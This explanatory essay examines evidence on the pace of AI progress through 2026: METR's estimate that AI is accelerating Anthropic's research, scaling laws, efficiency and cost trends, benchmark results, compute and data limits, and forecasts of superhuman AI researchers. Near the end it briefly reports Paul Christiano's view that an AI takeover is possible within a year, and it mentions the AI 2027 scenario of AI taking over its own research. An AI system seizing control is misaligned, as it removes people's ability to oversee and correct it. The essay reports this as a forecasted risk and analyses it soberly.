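METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's AI research. Its central estimate, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

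Readers can partly check the pace of improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. In Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's models gained 5.0 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, or 0.7 a month. They gained 11.4 points between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.8 in May 2026, or 1.4 a month. This agrees with METR's estimate, but it isn't independent support, because METR also used the index. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the exact ratio between the two monthly rates means little.

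Models also lose the top place on the index sooner than they used to. GPT-4 held it for about a year after its release in March 2023, while no later model has led for much more than three months. But stronger competition could shorten these leads even if progress were no faster.

### Computer use and other domains

METR compared models' time horizons across different kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), using existing benchmarks and estimates of how long their tasks take people. In science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of about 50 minutes to a few hours. In visual computer use, where a model looks at the screen and operates a mouse and keyboard, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, roughly two minutes. Poor tools for controlling the screen may partly explain the shorter horizons.

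Horizons for computer use were nevertheless growing at a similar rate. A 40- to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, computer use was about two years behind software. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system grew more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months.

Models have since become considerably better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of work on a simulated computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The odds of success rose only 1.4-fold, but the time per task, which accuracy doesn't measure, nearly halved. These are the models' own working times, so they can't be compared with METR's horizons.

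### Getting the same result with less computing

Models improve partly because developers spend more computing power on training them and partly because better methods use that power more efficiently. To separate the two, researchers fit a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size, training data and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in its training). In a simplified form that leaves out the data,

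error = A × (C × 2^(m/H))^(−α)

C is the training compute, m is the number of months since the start of the period, and A and α are constants that the researchers estimate. H is the number of months in which better methods halve the compute needed for a given result. Waiting H months reduces the error by as much as doubling C.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) used ImageNet results to estimate H, the time it takes for the compute needed to halve, at nine months, with a 95% interval of four to 25 months. At that rate, a network that needed 1,600 units of compute would need only 100 three years later. Better methods and more computing power had contributed about equally to progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found a similar halving time of about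 eight months, with an interval of five to 14 months.

These rates describe savings in compute, not in training data. Erdil and Besiroglu found that better methods mostly reduced the compute that networks needed, and did much less to reduce the number of pictures. After three years, training a network could therefore take one-sixteenth as much compute but almost as many pictures of cats. If the same holds for later methods, the gap in data efficiency between networks and children has narrowed far more slowly than the estimates for compute might suggest.

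In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues challenged the estimates for language. Those estimates implied that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed important innovations from small models to measure what each contributed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from published results that other innovations added less than another factor of ten.

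Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, with different amounts of compute. The transformer's advantage grew as compute increased. As a hypothetical example, if a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in small models, and this advantage triples with every hundredfold increase in compute, the new design will be 54 times as efficient in a model trained with a million times as much compute. By extrapolating from such experiments, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

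The old figure may therefore be roughly right for the largest models and far too high for small ones. Networks trained on what one child sees and hears are usually small, so they benefit least from methods that help mainly at large scale.

More recently, Kimi reported that changes in architecture, data and training made its K3 model about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2, which came out a year earlier. That is the same rate as halving the compute needed every nine months, though this is one company's estimate of its own work.

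### Falling cost

Users often care more about the price of a correct answer than about the compute used in training. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. A 13-fold annual drop would amount to at most about 47-fold in that time, so the rate evidently varies a great deal with the test and the score.

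Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and companies compete for customers. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and three colleagues, found a slower overall fall of five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for hardware and competition, the team attributed about a threefold yearly gain to better methods. This gain concerns the cost of running models, but it is close to the estimates for training. A 13-fold fall in cost describes how quickly an existing ability becomes cheaper, not how much more capable the best model has become.

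### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games need no language or specialist knowledge. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game, while leading models scored under 1%. The scoring accounts for how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a model that finishes a game after many unnecessary actions still gets a low score.

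By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. If these scores were shares of right answers, going from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months would multiply the odds of a right answer more than 230-fold. But the scores depend on efficiency and can jump when a model merely stops wasting moves, so the odds overstate how much more it can do.

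Astra's two results differ by 30 points, which shows how much depends on the software around a model. This software controls things such as what the model can remember from earlier moves. Still, it is hard to attribute the rise to a better setup alone, because models also improved greatly on the standard setup. In OpenAI's launch announcement for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation praised how efficiently that model learned to handle new environments. The result is also relevant to Dupoux and colleagues' proposal to compare how quickly people and machines learn new games. A model with fixed weights can now learn some simple games efficiently from what it observes while playing. Nobody has yet published a comparison with small children on these games.

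### From seeing to acting

A robot has to judge where things are, act, and correct its movements when something slips. Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November 2026. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time. The production lines are a real workplace, but similar parts arrive in similar places all day.

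General-purpose models do less well on varied tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had such models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The odds of success are 24 to 1 for the robot in the factory and 1.6 to 1 for Astra, but the difference reflects the tasks as well as the models. Both results come from the same month, and neither comes with an earlier score on the same test, so they don't show how fast models have been improving.

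Even a high success rate on each action can also mean frequent failures over a long sequence. If a robot had a 96% chance of handling each part correctly, and its mistakes were independent, it would pack 20 parts in a row without an error only 44% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it would have to handle each part correctly 99.5% of the time. That increase of less than four percentage points would raise its odds of success on each part from 24:1 to about 190:1.

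## Can exponential progress continue?

Several measures of AI progress have grown exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor over each equal period of time. This growth can probably continue for another year or two, because companies are already building the data centres it requires. Keeping the same pace into the 2030s is much harder, because either spending would have to grow beyond what today's economy could support, or better methods would have to produce most of the progress that now comes from extra computing power.

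### What is growing?

People use "exponential progress" to describe the computing power and money that go into models, the length of tasks that models can finish, and test scores. These quantities behave differently. The first four rows of the table and the figure for the capabilities index come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

| Quantity | Recent growth | What limits it |
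|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5-fold a year since 2020 | Chips, power and money |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold a year | The size of the economy |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Factories and spending |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold a year since 2023 | Chip design and manufacturing |
| METR's 50% time horizon | About 7-fold a year since 2023 | No fixed ceiling |
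| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year since September 2024 | No fixed ceiling |
| Share of right answers on a test | Varies | 100% |

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. If a developer spends 3.5 times as much each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, compute grows 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2-fold a year. Training compute has also grown faster than the supply of new chips, partly because developers have trained for longer and used a larger share of the world's chips, neither of which can continue indefinitely.

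Whether progress in outputs is exponential depends on the unit of measurement. The time horizon has grown exponentially, while the capabilities index has risen in a straight line, even though both cover many of the same models. A straight line on one scale can be an exponential on another, as with ability and odds. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that exponential growth in computing could produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between.

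### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Many things that grow exponentially for a while later level off, and their growth then traces an S-curve. A common formula for such a curve is

value = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve is steepest. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is almost exactly the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)). The table compares an exponential that doubles every period with two S-curves that start the same way.

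| Period | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | 1 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 60 | 204 | 506 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | 1 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39 | 72 | 91 |

Up to period 4, the three curves are within 15% of each other, a difference much smaller than the margins of error on METR's time horizons. METR therefore doesn't use S-curves for its trend. It has seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

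*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) disputes this. It fits an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the last from November 2025, and finds that the inflection point has already passed, on 6 June 2025. But it fits the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits their logarithms. In the paper's fit, an error of one hour counts the same for a horizon of ten minutes as for one of three hours, so the few newest models largely determine the curve.

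Later models have ruled out this particular curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, so a curve passing near that value would level off below five hours. By April 2026, Mythos Preview's horizon was well above five hours, even at the low end of its interval.

Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which overall ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. Suppose base ability rises from 1 to 10 and stops. If reasoning then multiplies it by 2, 4 and 8 in successive periods, the product goes from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. Someone who measured only the product would see steady doubling until reasoning levelled off too. Under this model, exponential growth would continue only as long as new breakthroughs arrived before the gains from earlier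 ones ran out.

In this model, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. An S-curve's proportional growth rate has already halved by its inflection point, so time horizons should have begun to double more slowly by now. METR's November update instead gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months, slightly shorter than before. The update used different tasks and only a few months have passed, so this is stronger evidence against the predicted date than against the idea of stacked S-curves. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

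### What a scaling law demands

Fitting curves to past results doesn't explain why progress should continue or stop. Scaling laws are more useful here because they connect results to inputs. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. A/Nᵃ is the part of the error due to too small a model, and B/Dᵇ is the part due to too little text. The constants A and B set the size of these two parts, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

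Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from the position and colour of dots in a published chart, and found that the original formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded b too much, and their software had stopped before it found the best fit. They had also reported margins of error so narrow that they would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them. The corrected formula is

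L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 before rounding. More scale can reduce only the second and third terms. Halving the second means doubling N^0.348, so N must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.348), or about 7.3. Halving the third means increasing D by a factor of 2^(1/0.366), or about 6.7. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving both terms takes 7.3 × 6.7, or about 49 times the compute.

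| Yearly growth in training compute | Where such a rate could come from | Years to halve both terms |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | The average since 2020 | 2.4 |
| 4.5-fold | A slightly slower version of that trend | 2.6 |
| 2.5-fold | Growth in line with sales of AI chips | 4.2 |
| 1.5-fold | Better chips alone, with flat spending | 9.6 |

The first two rates both lie within Epoch AI's margin of error for the trend, which runs from fourfold to sixfold a year.

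The factor of 49 depends on how the scaling law is fitted. Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponents would make it 88. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits much of the same data with a data exponent of 0.44 to 0.46, which lowers the factor to about 33. With any of these fits, each further halving multiplies the required compute by the same factor, so steady progress depends on exponentially growing inputs. At 49-fold, three halvings take more than 100,000 times the original compute. If a developer started with one unit of compute and added one more each year, the first halving would take 48 years and the second more than 2,300.

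The law doesn't measure how useful a model becomes. Halving both terms for Chinchilla would lower its total error only from 1.97 to 1.90, or 4%, but a small improvement in predicting text can make a large difference to what a model can do. The formula also describes one way of training with one set of methods, and the case for continued progress depends largely on changing those.

### Can better methods replace computing power?

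If better methods make each unit of compute 2.5 times as effective every year, which is close to published estimates, then 4.5-fold annual growth in compute has the same effect as 11-fold growth (4.5 × 2.5) with unchanged methods. Both terms would then halve in 1.6 years instead of 2.6. With flat spending and compute growing 1.5-fold a year, they would halve in 2.9 years instead of 9.6. Progress could therefore continue even if spending stopped growing, as long as methods kept improving at the same rate. That is a big assumption, because many past gains appeared only at large scale, and researchers need compute to find new ones.

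Reinforcement learning has probably been the most important recent change in method. According to Epoch AI, the capabilities index rose by six points a year for models without reasoning training, and by 14 points a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Some of that gain may be temporary. While reinforcement learning used only a small share of training compute, developers could increase that share quickly, so the compute spent on it grew much faster than the total. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

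Models can also produce their own training data. Suppose a model solves a maths problem in one attempt out of 50. Its chance of getting at least one right answer in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%. If software can recognise the right answer, the developer can train the next model on it, and that model will need fewer attempts. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that reasoning models are already contributing to their successors in this way. This works well for mathematics and code, but no program can pick out the best of 200 ideas for new research.

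### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Better models could help researchers find better methods, which would lead to still better models. METR tested part of this argument when it assessed Anthropic, and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal benchmark results, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

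The estimate varied between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic may be ahead in using AI for research, or part of the doubling may be specific to its models and measurements. Outsiders can't settle this because of Anthropic's redactions, which METR says the company made to withhold information that could help its competitors.

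Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. She took no part in the assessment herself. Suppose that in a normal year, extra compute contributes two units of progress and better methods three. To reach ten units with the same growth in compute, methods have to contribute eight, which is 2.7 times as much. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, then

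rate of discovery = √(research work × experiments)

If the number of experiments stays the same, research work has to increase by a factor of 2.7², or about sevenfold. Cotra's own range for this step is four- to ninefold. She then raises her estimate to about tenfold because the easiest discoveries come first.

Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold, but this is weak confirmation. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report in May, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and framing. METR's own research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

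A faster pace is not yet a runaway process. For that, each improvement would have to cause a further improvement at least as large. If it causes one that is s times as large, the total is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1 / (1 − s)

as long as s is less than 1. At s = 0.2 the feedback adds 25% to every improvement, and at s = 0.5 it doubles it. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. In this simplified version, that puts s between 0.1 and 0.2.

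Naam wrote in September, before METR published its assessment. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, AI made progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast, which corresponds to an s of about 0.43. If AI made progress only 1.4 times as fast, the lower estimate, s would be about 0.24, close to the top of Naam's range. Both figures are well below 1, but s could rise as models take over more of the research, or fall as ideas get harder to find.

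If s rose above 1, growth could be faster than exponential. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. *From AGI to ASI* points out that real conditions typically slow such growth long before that, which again produces an S-curve.

Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. There are signs of bottlenecks elsewhere. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* summarises an October Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people had to review it all. Research also requires judgement, and METR found models weaker at it. The 2026 evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up research at one leading company, but the claim that the process can sustain itself is still an extrapolation.

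### An early warning about computing power

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and three colleagues found that recent progress in areas such as image recognition and translation had depended heavily on extra computing power. They concluded that progress along the same lines was rapidly becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. To continue, researchers would need much more efficient methods or would have to move to other kinds of machine learning.

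They were too pessimistic about how much developers could and would spend. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. But the reasoning behind the warning was largely sound. A cost that rises 3.5-fold a year rises more than 1,800-fold in six years, and developers did need more efficient methods as well as more money. The same increase could not happen again from today's level of spending. If a training run costs $1 billion, another 1,800-fold rise would make it $1.8 trillion.

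### Is there enough text?

Under the scaling law, each halving of the two terms requires 6.7 times as much text. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the next halving would take about 240 trillion and the one after that about 1,600 trillion. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. By that estimate, one more halving would use most of the stock, and a second would need over five times the entire stock.

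Developers can partly avoid this limit by using images, video and model-written text, or by putting more of their compute into reinforcement learning. They could also try to get more out of each sentence, as children do. Under the present law, however, progress widens the gap in data efficiency. With every halving, the ratio of words a model has trained on to words a five-year-old has heard grows 6.7-fold.

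### Chips, power and money

Training runs have become longer as well as larger. Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training a leading model has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because newer chips and methods overtake them. On current trends, developers will reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips more quickly.

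The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. If Hyperion is the largest site then, the computing power of the largest site will have grown about 2.2-fold a year from November 2026, less than half as fast as training compute has been growing. This isn't a strict limit on training compute, because developers can combine several sites for one training run.

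Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) identifies the world's total supply of AI computing power as the main constraint. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the computing power of all working AI chips at the end of 2025. This let them expand faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If they start with 20% and their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's supply grows threefold, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply.

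To keep up fourfold growth at that point, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even after allowing for better chips. This spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of everything the world produces. If it doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Even without that, it doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies could still buy better chips and train new models on a flat budget.

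Money could become scarce sooner than that. AI spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies, so further growth depends increasingly on investors and customers. Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. According to The Next Web, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. The main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters linked the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centres.

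AI Forecast Ledger cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Anthropic's annualised revenue, however, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. If revenue like Anthropic's continues to grow, developers can pay for more chips whatever happens to share prices. A fall in share prices matters more to companies that have to borrow or sell stock to build.

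Local opposition is another risk. On 3 November, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all local ballot measures on the subject, Political Wire reported. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. Developers can build elsewhere, so these votes may raise costs and cause delays without reducing the total built by much. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so any effect on computing power would appear mostly in 2028 or later.

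### What would prove the forecasts wrong?

METR's assessment led several forecasters to expect faster progress. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own research during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

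The group's forecasts have changed quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with such a system would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Kokotajlo still gave only a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

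After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now considered a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the original scenario. Much of this change rests on one assessment of one company, so correcting that assessment could move the date back just as quickly.

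Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also changed his mind. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months. This is a claim about risk, so a year without a takeover would not disprove it.

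The forecasters mostly don't say what would refute them, so most of the conditions in this table are inferences from their claims.

| Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 | At the start of 2028, leading companies still depend on human researchers, and nobody has deliberately slowed down |
| Patel: by 2030, AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | In 2030, human experts still do clearly better in some fields |
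| Naam: no sudden explosion of capabilities soon | The pace doubles again and again while growth in compute stays the same |
| Ge and colleagues: a plateau is plausible unless new breakthroughs arrive | Time horizons keep doubling at the same rate through 2027 without a new kind of training |
| Epoch AI: growth in leading developers' compute will slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy | Their compute still grows about fourfold a year in the early 2030s in an otherwise ordinary economy |

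Several of these forecasts can be right at the same time. Compute could grow more slowly after 2028 while better methods keep capabilities rising, and AI could speed up research considerably without setting off an explosion. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 is the easiest to test soon and would be the hardest to reconcile with a plateau.

If the best models' time horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, it will grow from Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours in April 2026 to about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, by the end of 2027. A result below 100 hours would mean that growth had slowed sharply. To distinguish these outcomes, METR would need tasks that take people months.
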